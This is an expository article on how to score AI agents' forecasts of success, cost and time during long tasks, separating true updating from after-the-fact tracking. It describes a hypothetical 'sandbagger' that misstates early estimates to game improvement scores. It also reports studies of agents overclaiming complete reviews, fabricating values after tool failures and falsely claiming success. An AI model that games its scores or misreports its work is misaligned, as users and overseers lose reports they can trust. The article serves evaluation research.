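# Distinguishing genuine updating from post hoc tracking when evaluating AI agents' estimates

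## What AI agents estimate during a task, and how estimates are scored

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands or searching the web, and respond to the results. Agents now work on single tasks for hours, and their users want forecasts along the way of how likely the task is to succeed and how much more it will cost. The agent's estimates usually change as it works. A change may reflect a better forecast of what has not happened yet, which is *updating*, or it may only repeat a result the agent has already seen, which is *tracking*. Both can make the estimates look more accurate over time, but only updating gives users advance warning.

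### One task, from instruction to hidden tests

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 programming problems drawn from 41 code repositories. One comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue whose search results left out the identifier linking a book to Project Runeberg, a Nordic digital library. For each problem, the agent receives a description, a list of requirements and the code. It then works in a loop, as *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. It forms a plan, calls a tool, looks at the result, and repeats these steps until it submits its work or runs out of budget.

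Each pass through the loop is a *step*, and the whole attempt, from the instruction to the end, is a *run*. A run is also commonly called a "trial", as in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, or an "episode", the term Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) prefer in *The Horizon Gap*. Chen and colleagues use "agent" for only the model and its prompting, while Anthropic also includes the surrounding software, known as the harness. The wider sense suits estimates better because the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness.

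In the Open Library run reported in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the agent submitted a one-line patch (a set of edits to the code) that added the Runeberg field to the list of fields a search fetches by default. Hidden tests then checked the patch. This design goes back to *SWE-bench* (2023), for which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected problems that human developers had already fixed, along with the tests those developers wrote. Some tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch, while others already pass and must keep passing. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix counts as a failure, the same as no fix.

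The one-line patch failed. A different function, which shapes the search output, still dropped the field.

Each run is scored 1 or 0, with no partial credit, which makes the agent's forecasts easy to score. But the result can be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a faulty repair to seaborn, a Python plotting library, that passed because the tests weren't thorough enough. It also cites an earlier finding that agents can pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset, without fixing the problem. An agent's "chance of success" is therefore, strictly, its chance of passing the tests.

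### What agents state, and who uses the answers

Agents are most often asked to estimate their chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for this estimate after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 calls per task. If Y is the outcome and h is everything in the run up to step t (the instruction, the actions and their results), then the estimate c at step t should equal P(Y = 1 | h). Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defends this target over asking whether the current step is correct. A long task has many valid routes, so "correct" is often undefined for a single step, while the outcome can always be checked.

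Agents also estimate how much they will spend. The usual unit is the token, a fragment of a word, and providers bill for the tokens a model reads and writes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents inspect a repository and predict their own token use before starting work. Token use is hard to predict. An agent's most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest run on the same problem, and in the most extreme case it cost thirty times as much.

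Once a run is under way, it matters whether the agent is asked to forecast its total token use or only what remains. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) splits the total T into the amount already used, S, and the remainder, R = T − S. Forecasts of T become more accurate during the run even if the agent gets no better at predicting R, because S makes up a growing share of T. For example, if an agent has used 900,000 of an eventual million tokens and misjudges the remainder by half, its forecast of the total is off by only 5%. Asking for R avoids this problem. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so, and lets the agent answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Its questions cover tokens and, in a simulated warehouse, dollars, weeks and storage space.

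Time forecasts are simpler to elicit. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked "How long will it take you to complete this task" and requested a single number of minutes. The wording still affects the estimate. In a preliminary study, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave an estimate about four times longer for a skilled human professional than for itself.

When a task has a written list of requirements, as in SWE-Bench Pro, evaluators can ask the agent the more specific question of which requirements its patch will meet. The answers are hard to convert into a chance of success. In a five-task pilot by Jiang and colleagues, the agent's patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, yet only one of the five tasks counted as solved. An agent can also state a plan, but evaluators can score it only if it contains something checkable, such as the files the agent will edit or the number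 of tokens each phase will take. Bai and colleagues request this token breakdown.

Whoever runs the agent uses its estimates to decide whether to let it continue, stop it, or call in a person. For code review, Kaddour and colleagues envision accepting patches with high estimates automatically and sending the rest to a human. Bai and colleagues suggest warning the customer before an expensive run starts. Lin and colleagues tested a rule that stops a run when the agent declares its task impossible. The rule saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

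An agent that overestimates its chance of success can accept jobs that lose money on average. In one of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, an agent could accept or decline a job that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so the job is worth taking only when p exceeds 0.5. An agent that estimates its chance at 0.7 when the true chance is 0.4 accepts the job and loses an average of 20 cents each time. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

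### Three ways of asking

The most direct way to get an estimate is to ask the agent during the run. Hathidara's prompt requires an action on one line and a number from 0 to 100 on the next, at every step. The agent answers with its full working context, but asking may change what is being estimated. Answering uses tokens, which affects any estimate of token use. If the answers stay in the history, they may also influence later actions or pull later estimates towards earlier ones.

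Hathidara records a missing or malformed number as 0.5. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the untrained model produced a readable number only 8% of the time, so most of its recorded estimates there were this default. Some of the improvement after training must therefore come from the model learning to give a readable number.

In *replay*, the researcher records a run, cuts it at some step, shows the model everything up to the cut, and asks for an estimate. This avoids interfering with the run, and Lin and colleagues chose it because estimating itself uses tokens. But reading a record may differ from being in the middle of the work, especially if the record lacks the model's private reasoning. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, sometimes by continuing the original session and sometimes by replaying a transcript that included the reasoning. Accuracy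 was nearly the same either way. It fell sharply when they removed timestamps, other time cues and the encrypted reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38. These results suggest that the transcript's contents matter more than whether the session is live, but they come from only 23 tasks and a question about the past, and forecasts could behave differently.

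The remaining option is to ask for the estimate in a *separate conversation*. Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent, built on the same model, before, during and after the coding run. This agent could read the code but not change or run it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected the forecast in one session and measured the time in another. Neither method disturbs the run, but the forecast is about a typical run of the task. Because runs of the same task differ so much, even an ideal forecaster would be somewhat off.

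An estimate made in a separate conversation also depends on how the request is framed. One reviewing agent saw the Open Library patch and put its chance of success at 85%. Another, told to look for problems, found the function that dropped the field and put the chance at 25%.

### Scoring a chance of success

The standard score for a probability estimate is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where lower is better. The Open Library patch failed, so Y = 0. The estimate of 0.85 scores (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225, and the estimate of 0.25 scores 0.0625. If the patch had passed, the two estimates would have scored 0.0225 and 0.5625. For many runs, the overall score is the average.

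The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. Let p be that probability and c the number it states.

Expected score = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on c, and the squared term is zero only when c = p. Absolute error lacks this property. With p = 0.6, the expected absolute error is 0.6 − 0.2c, which is lowest at c = 1, so a forecaster trying to score well would claim certainty.

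*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the runs to which it gives an estimate of 70% should succeed. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. To compute it, evaluators sort the estimates into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and find the gap between the average estimate and the share of successes in each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of estimates in each bin.

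*AUROC* measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The *Brier skill score* compares a forecaster with a simple baseline rule. It equals 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score). A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. The obvious baseline is to predict the average success rate every time.

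A small example shows how far these measures can come apart. An agent attempts ten tasks and solves four, three from an easier group of five and one from a harder group of five. Three forecasters give their estimates:

| Forecaster | Estimates (easier / harder group) | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sorted | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
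| Inflated | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.71 | −0.54 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are no help in deciding which task to hand to a person. The inflated forecaster ranks the tasks just as well as the sorted one, but anyone who used its numbers as stated would do better with the average.

Real agents can closely resemble the inflated forecaster. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested agents on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The agents' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.593, somewhat better than guessing, but its Brier score was 0.523, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" to everything.

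Inflated estimates are easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues took GPT-5.2-Codex's after-the-fact reviews, which had a calibration error of 0.42, and applied Platt scaling, a standard formula that maps stated probabilities onto observed frequencies. The error fell to 0.01. But this rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it could not change their AUROC, which was a poor 0.58. The estimates became accurate on average but were no better at identifying bad patches.

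AUROC has the opposite limitation, since it depends only on the order of the estimates and not on their values. Hathidara trained an agent's estimates on WebShop with several scoring formulas, including absolute error, and all of them reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. These similar results don't show that properness is unimportant, because an improper formula such as absolute error could distort the estimates' values without changing their order.

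### Scoring costs and times

The Brier score requires a yes-or-no outcome, so estimates of amounts need a different score. Ouyang and colleagues use the average absolute error in tokens. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use the factor by which a forecast is off, so forecasts of 5 minutes and 20 minutes for a 10-minute run are equally wrong. Lin and colleagues score ranges. A range scores zero unless it contains the actual amount remaining, and if it does, they deduct more for a wider range. If 100,000 tokens remain, a range of 80,000 to 120,000 scores 1 − 40,000/100,000 = 0.6.

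Skill can be calculated here too, since any error can be divided by the error of a simple rule. Ouyang and colleagues use the median cost in past runs with the same model and benchmark as the rule. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the agent's own estimates had 94% of the rule's error, averaged over forecasts for single model calls and for whole runs, which gives a skill of 0.06. A statistical model that was trained on records of earlier runs and did not query the agent had a skill of 0.31.

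## How updating differs from tracking

The probability an agent should state at step t, P(Y = 1 | h_t), changes as evidence arrives and becomes exactly 0 or 1 once the agent sees a decisive result. A perfectly rational agent would therefore follow the visible results closely, and so would an agent with no foresight. Tracking is not an error, but evaluators need to decide how much credit it deserves.

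### Definitions

An agent's full history, h_t, includes the results it has seen, v_t, such as tests that passed or failed, error messages and the number of steps used. It also contains the task description, the code the agent has read and its own reasoning.

An agent is *tracking* when its estimate at step t, written c_t, adds nothing to the visible results:

P(Y = 1 | v_t, c_t) = P(Y = 1 | v_t)

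If an agent is only *tracking*, someone who has already read the test log would learn nothing more about the outcome from its estimate. An agent is *updating* when it revises its estimate to be more informative about what is still unsettled.

Evaluators can't observe these probabilities, so they compare scores instead. They set a baseline rule that turns v_t into a probability, such as "0.5 until the tests run, then 0 or 1", and give no credit to an estimate that scores no better than the baseline over many runs. Rescaling inflated estimates first makes the comparison fairer.

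Even a very crude baseline can be hard to beat. Hathidara tested one on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The baseline used only the step number and lowered its estimate at every step. With all steps pooled, it ranked successes above failures at least as well as the trained agents' stated confidence did.

The *reveal point* is the first step at which the agent can see evidence that settles the outcome. It may come well before the run ends, for example when an agent runs the decisive test and then spends several steps writing a summary. Some runs have no reveal point. In the Open Library run, the hidden tests ran only after the agent submitted its patch, so every estimate during that run was a forecast.

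Telling updating from tracking takes many runs. Identical first estimates are only weak evidence of tracking. In one check, Hathidara's untrained agent gave exactly 0.50 at the first step on all 64 tasks, as a pure tracker might, but it could rank tasks well after the first feedback from the game. Its average confidence on a task over the first three steps distinguished the tasks it tended to solve from those it did not with an AUROC of 0.825.

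### Three agents on the same 100 tasks

Suppose three agents attempt the same 100 tasks and all succeed on the same 50. Every run lasts ten steps, and the result is visible from step 8.

- The *tracker* gives 0.5 on every task until step 8.
- The *forecaster* gives 0.8 on 50 tasks, of which 40 succeed, and 0.2 on the other 50, of which 10 succeed.
- The *sandbagger* believes exactly what the forecaster believes, but at step 1 it gives 0.2 on every task. From step 2 it is honest.

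From step 8, all three give 1 for successes and 0 for failures.

The tracker's Brier score before the reveal point is 0.5² = 0.25. Half the tasks succeed, so the tracker is perfectly calibrated at every step, and calibration alone can't expose it. The forecaster's score on the tasks it rates at 0.8 is

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

and the other group gives the same figure by symmetry. At step 1, the sandbagger scores 0.16 on the tasks it really does rate at 0.2. On the tasks it privately rates at 0.8, it scores 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52. The average is 0.34.

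The table adds a fourth agent, a tracker that sees its result at step 8 but idles until step 28 before ending the run.

| Agent | Step 1 | Steps 2–7 | Last estimate | Average over the run | Improvement, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.16 |
| Sandbagger | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.34 |
| Tracker | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Idling tracker | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

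Lower is better in every column except the last, where an evaluator who rewards improvement would prefer a higher number.

### Last estimate, average or improvement

Scoring only the last estimate makes the agents indistinguishable. Platforms for human forecasters have faced the same problem. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced scores averaged over time, so that players would gain from being right early and not from "sneaking in with a prediction at the end". In the comments on *exploring metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the post's author noted that Metaculus' forecasts get a better Brier score when evaluated at resolution than over all times.

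Averaging over the run ranks the three ten-step agents correctly. The forecaster averages 7 × 0.16 / 10 = 0.112, the sandbagger (0.34 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.130, and the tracker 7 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.175. But every step after the reveal point adds a perfect score of zero, so an agent can lower its average by taking as many extra steps as its budget allows. The idling tracker averages 7 × 0.25 / 28 = 0.0625, which beats the forecaster's ten-step average, and six extra steps would have been enough to do so.

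An average score can also hide a late start. In *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) compare a person who gives 75% on both days of a two-day question with one who gives 75% only on the second day. Both get the same average Brier score, although the first day's forecast was harder to make. Schuler and colleagues propose giving a missing forecast the worst possible score. They would also weight errors more heavily as the outcome approaches, because later forecasts can draw on more information. For agents, the penalty for missing forecasts is more useful than the weighting, which would make the evaluation worse if any of the late steps came after the reveal point.

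Rewarding improvement reverses the agents' ranking. All the agents finish with a perfect score of 0, so each one's improvement equals the score of its first estimate, and the agent with the worst first estimate ranks highest. The sandbagger improves by 0.34, the tracker by 0.25 and the forecaster by 0.16. This gives agents a reason to misstate their early estimates, and detecting this requires separate methods.

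Improvement scoring is useful in training. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play Twenty Questions. Each question earned a reward based on log b_t − log b_(t−1), where b_t is the probability the model assigned to the secret word after turn t. Over a game, these differences add up to the final log probability minus the initial one, so a model that starts lower has more to gain. Auzina and colleagues also replaced negative rewards with zero, so a model whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 and then returned to 0.4 would earn log 2, about 0.69, for no net progress.

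The method still worked well. Auzina and colleagues' larger model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 33.7% of test games, against 24.4% for the same model trained with a standard method that rewarded only the outcome. The flaws probably mattered little because the researchers took the probabilities from the model's internal token probabilities instead of asking the model for them, and because the reward was meant to identify good questions, not to grade forecasting.

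Rewarding an agent for how much it revises its estimates is riskier. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine four hidden coin flips, with sixteen equally likely outcomes. An agent can either see all four flips at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The absolute changes in its sixteen probabilities add up to 1.875 if it sees everything and 3 if it learns in stages, so rewarding this total favours learning less. The squared changes add up to 0.94 and 0.44, so rewarding them favours learning more. For a rational agent, the expected squared changes add up to the total expected gain in accuracy, however many stages the learning takes.

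### The argument for a cut-off at the reveal point

The idling tracker suggests ignoring estimates made after the reveal point. The argument for doing so runs as follows.

1. Forecasting credit is for information about the outcome that a user could not get by applying a simple rule to the visible results.
2. From the reveal point on, the visible results settle the outcome, so a simple rule that reads them is always right.
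3. No estimate can score better than a rule that is always right.
4. Estimates from the reveal point on therefore add no such information, and they should earn no forecasting credit.

The expected Brier score at step t is (c_t − p_t)² + p_t(1 − p_t), where c_t is the agent's estimate and p_t is the true chance of success. The agent controls only the first term. The second term measures the remaining uncertainty, and it falls to zero at the reveal point for every agent. The forecaster's score therefore drops from 0.16 to 0 at step 8 only because the test removes that uncertainty.

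Giving credit for accuracy regardless of its source grades an agent that waits and tracks events above one that forecasts them, which defeats the purpose of asking for estimates in advance. Someone could still coherently hold that view and reject the opening premise.

Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a similar cut-off on a public forecasting site. The site closes a question as of the date the event happened, even if confirmation comes later, and counts only forecasts made through the previous day.

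A cut-off needs care when its timing depends on the outcome. An agent that keeps trying until its tests pass will see a success at once, but may know that it has failed only when the budget runs out. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked through a question with this shape. An event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves negatively. A forecaster gives c for two weeks and then 0. If the event happens, the average score is (1 − c)². If it doesn't, the two weeks of error are only a small part of the year, and the average is (2/52)c². The expected score is

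0.1(1 − c)² + 0.9 × (2/52)c²

which is lowest at c = 0.74. The forecaster believes 10% and does best by stating 74%. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open itself.

The remedy is to fix the weight of every moment in advance. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that when a question resolves early, the time left until its scheduled close still counts in the average, with a score of 0. Evaluators of agents can't apply this rule directly to Brier scores, because 0 is a perfect Brier score, whereas on the Metaculus scale it means no better than chance. They can instead score the agent's gain over the baseline, which is the baseline's Brier score minus the agent's. They add up the gains from each step before the reveal point, count each later step as zero, and divide the total by a step budget set before the run.

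With a constant baseline of 0.5 before the reveal point and a budget of ten steps, the forecaster gains 0.09 at each of seven steps, for a total of 0.63 and a score of 0.063. The sandbagger loses 0.09 at step 1 and gains 0.09 at each of the next six steps, for a total of 0.45 and a score of 0.045. The tracker scores exactly zero, and idling doesn't raise its score.

### Cases that strain the rule

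Evidence often suggests an outcome without settling it. Suppose a visible test fails at step 5, and in past runs 30% of agents recovered from such a failure and went on to succeed. The reveal point has not arrived, because p_t is still well above zero. But the baseline should now use the failed test and predict 0.3, which scores 0.21 on average. An agent that also answers 0.3 is tracking, while one that drops to 0 is overreacting and scores a worse 0.3. A third agent can tell which bugs it is able to repair, so it gives 0.6 on half of these runs and 0 on the rest, and is calibrated on both. It scores 0.12. Although a failed test prompted its revision, it earns credit for the gain of 0.09 because it extracted more information from the failure than the baseline did.

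A harder problem is that the score penalizes an agent for seeking out decisive evidence early. Suppose the forecaster runs the decisive test at step 3 instead of step 8. It then has only two unsettled steps in which to gain over the baseline, so its score falls from 0.063 to 2 × 0.09 / 10 = 0.018, even though the user learns the outcome five steps sooner. An agent trained on this score might learn to delay its tests.

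Returning to the plain average over the run would not help, because a tracker that ran the test at step 3 would average 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05 and beat the original forecaster without predicting anything. Evaluators could instead use what Metaculus calls a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one specified time. If they pick a step before any agent could have seen the result, testing early does not worsen an agent's score.

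The decision to look for evidence deserves its own reward, separate from the forecasting grade. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes such a reward for agents that search for documents. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are. The agent earns a reward when the retrieved evidence makes its answers less uncertain than they would be without it. Misleading evidence can also reduce uncertainty, so this reward should not replace checking the forecast against the outcome.

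Some agents are slow to admit a failure that is already visible. If an agent still gives 0.5 at step 10 after its decisive test failed at step 8, the cut-off leaves its forecasting score unchanged. Misreporting finished work is common, however, and needs a separate grade. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Poor forecasting can't explain these reports, because the evidence was in the agents' own context.

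Before penalising an agent for being slow to update on a failure, evaluators need to check that the failure was visible. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Nearly all of the variation depended on whether the tool's response explicitly signalled the failure, and agents that received a clear signal reported the failure honestly. An empty response that an expert would recognise as a failure is therefore a poor reveal point. The first step at which a simple rule could read the result from the log is safer.

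A forecast can also be right for a bad reason, such as luck or a shortcut. Luck is easier to rule out because it averages out over many runs, whereas a shortcut can keep working. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor called EarlyEval reached an AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken any action. When comparing only attempts at the same task, its AUROC was exactly 0.500. Before the first action, the predictor could recognise hard tasks but could not distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

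Whether such a forecast deserves credit depends on the baseline. It beats the overall success rate and would help a user decide which tasks to assign to a person, but it adds nothing to a baseline that already uses each task's success rate. The 0.8 and 0.2 in the worked example might also reflect only which tasks are easy. A good score in that example is evidence that the forecasts contain useful information, but more controlled comparisons are needed to identify its source.

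### Grading recognition of results

Tracking is still useful when it is prompt. Few users read every log, and an agent that reliably reports its own failures keeps them from relying on broken work. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Late judgements can be valuable even when the agent never sees the official result. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 for separating right answers from wrong ones, far better than at earlier steps. Using that last estimate to decide whether to start again worked better than intervening during the run. They call this failure detection, as opposed to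 failure prediction. The agents had no answer key, so their last estimates were still forecasts of a hidden grade, but they came too late to prevent a wasted first attempt.

The objection is right that tracking has value, and evaluators can reward it with a second grade without giving it forecasting credit. This grade, *recognition*, measures how accurately and promptly an agent reports a result it can already see. Evaluators can compute the Brier score from the reveal point on and count the steps before the estimate matches the result. An agent that stays at 0.5 for three steps after a decisive failure would have a Brier score of 0.25 over those steps and a delay of at least three steps.

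*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) similarly separates two measurements. A read-only query collects the agent's stated probability that a task can be completed, and a different test checks whether the agent recognises the situation in a run it has carried out.

Recognition grades should be based on the state of the system, such as its files or database, not on the agent's description of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed success when the system state showed otherwise. The rate of these false claims ranged from 13% to 89% across models. Language models used as judges often missed them because they treated a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete.

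In the worked example, the forecaster, the sandbagger and the tracker all get a perfect recognition grade because their estimates are exact from step 8. A user who only needs to know whether a finished run succeeded could rely on any of them, but a user who wants to stop likely failures at step 1 would need the forecaster.

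## Scoring the first estimate

An estimate made at step 1 is early enough to be used in deciding whether to start a run at all. Its score means little if the agent had already seen part of the result or could change its answer afterwards, so evaluators need the agent to commit to its first estimate before it sees any of the result.

### What makes an estimate a commitment

A committed estimate meets four conditions. The agent gives it before receiving any feedback on its own attempt. The evaluator's software stamps it with the time or step number. Nobody can edit or delete it, although the agent may add later estimates. Its definition of success stays the same until the end of the run.

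Reading the task and the code doesn't count as feedback, because neither shows how the attempt is going, but running code might count. Kaddour and colleagues didn't let their pre-run forecaster run code, because if it could try out a solution, it might judge its own half-finished attempt instead of the task.

The ban on editing comes from human forecasting. Good Judgment Open doesn't let people withdraw from a question or delete a forecast, because they could otherwise do so once a bad score became likely. An agent with write access to its own log could do the same, so evaluators should keep its estimates somewhere it can't access.

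The definition of success should fix the budget as well as the tests. An agent that gives a 60% chance of finishing within 70 tool calls has not given a probability for finishing within 100. Evaluators should also write a rule for faulty tests before they know whose scores it would improve. Good Judgment Open uses data as first released and ignores later revisions, but reserves the right to review obvious errors, as when it queried a United Nations figure for Pakistan that was a thousand times too high.

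### Solving the task before forecasting it

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, in a chain of thought that providers often hide. On a short task, a model can solve the whole problem there and check the solution before it states its chance of success. The model is then judging a finished answer, even though its estimate looks like a forecast.

Suppose a model can solve half of a set of short problems and can always tell when it has succeeded. If it estimates its probability of success after hidden reasoning, it correctly answers 1 or 0 every time, for a Brier score of 0. Without reasoning, it might only be able to answer 0.5 for each problem, for a score of 0.25. The difference comes from its ability to check answers rather than from foresight.

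Barkan and colleagues prevented this leak on short tasks by setting the reasoning budget to zero. Their prompt also told models not to solve the problem, but an instruction alone would be hard to enforce when the reasoning is hidden. They acknowledge that their results describe models with an important ability switched off. The alternative is to use tasks too long to finish in hidden reasoning. A model may still sketch a likely fix before giving its estimate, but it can't find out whether the fix works.

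### Three experiments on first and later estimates

Barkan and colleagues published three experiments in December 2025. The first used 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each problem and attempted it separately. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake".

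Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could rank the problems better than chance. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to rank problems better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so greater general ability evidently doesn't guarantee a better first estimate. Several of the GPT and Llama models still ranked problems better than most Claude models did.

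The second experiment, which used the $1 job offers described earlier, tested whether models learn from experience. Each model went through 2⁹ = 512 sequences of nine offers, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems. The researchers drew on 271 problems that all the models tested up to then had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Half the jobs were therefore solvable, and past results didn't help predict which kind would come next. A perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per offer, while one that accepted everything would earn nothing.

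This design rules out tracking. The model gives its estimate for each job before attempting it, so a better estimate on the ninth job can't come from seeing that job's result.

Most models' AUROC rose only slightly over the nine jobs, and for several smaller models it fell. Average estimates stayed above 0.5 for every model. Even so, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they turned down more jobs. By the fifth offer, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, the ideal rate, whereas GPT-4.1 barely changed and kept earning roughly nothing. Like rescaling, lowering every estimate can improve the Brier score without helping a model choose between two jobs.

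The third experiment, on SWE-bench Verified, collected an estimate after every tool call. Ten model versions, including GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning, worked on 499 problems and gave one more estimate after submitting their work. They were told that the accuracy of their estimates mattered, not whether they solved the problem. As in the Open Library run, every estimate before submission was a forecast.

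The first of these estimates came after one tool call, so it isn't strictly a commitment made in advance, although a single call is unlikely to provide much evidence about whether the eventual fix will work.

Barkan and colleagues expected estimates to improve as the models got to know each task. For most models they didn't:

- **Overconfidence.** All ten versions were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more so, on average, as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less so.
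- **Ranking.** AUROC was significantly higher after submission than at step 1 for only four versions: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.
- **Reasoning.** The reasoning models did no better than the others on either measure, and sometimes did worse.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the run and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which separated successes from failures. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but eventually closed the gap. Suppose all estimates start near 0.6 and reach 0.9 by step 10 on eventual successes but only by step 40 on eventual failures. The estimates are then most useful around step 10, and an evaluator who compared only the first and last would miss that peak.

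Later points on these curves mix fresh estimates with old ones from finished runs, because when a model submitted early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to step 70. Comparing the estimate at step 1 with the one after submission avoids this problem.

The models date from 2024 and 2025. Even the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are more than a year old, so current models may be more or less overconfident than these were.

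### First estimates from newer models

Kaddour and colleagues tested a slightly later generation of models in February 2026, on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The table compares estimates made before the run with reviews of the finished patch. The skill scores are calculated from the published Brier scores, using each model's actual success rate as the baseline.

| Model | Success rate | Average estimate before / after | AUROC before / after | Skill before / after |
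|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 73% | 0.62 / 0.58 | −0.5 / −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 77% | 0.53 / 0.51 | −3.5 / −2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 61% | 0.64 / 0.55 | −0.7 / −0.8 |

All six skill scores are negative, and even answering "50%" to every task would have given a better Brier score than any of these estimates.

For all three models, the estimate made before any work ranked the tasks slightly better than the one made with the patch visible. With only 100 tasks, no single difference is statistically significant. The AUROC of GPT-5.2-Codex's first estimate, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

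More information can mislead an evaluator. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in another project, which it had no way to look up. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and gave 82%. The patch failed, so the Brier scores were 0.20 for the forecaster and 0.67 for the reviewer.

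Opus 4.5's confidence fell during the runs, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen in the earlier experiment. Its average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. Its overconfidence disappeared, but its estimates dropped by an average of 46 points on runs that succeeded and 38 points on runs that failed. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

It isn't clear why the two studies differ. Kaddour and colleagues used different models and harder tasks, and had a second agent read the record of the run instead of asking the agent doing the work. In both studies, though, average confidence changed a lot without a matching gain in the ability to identify failures.

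### Does scoring the first estimate punish learning?

Judging an agent on its first estimate may seem unfair, because it has the least information at the start and some things are unknowable then. Hathidara tested an untrained agent whose opening estimates, like EarlyEval's predictions, barely separated good attempts at a task from bad ones (AUROC 0.53). Scoring only the first estimate also gives no credit to an agent that starts out unsure and then learns quickly.

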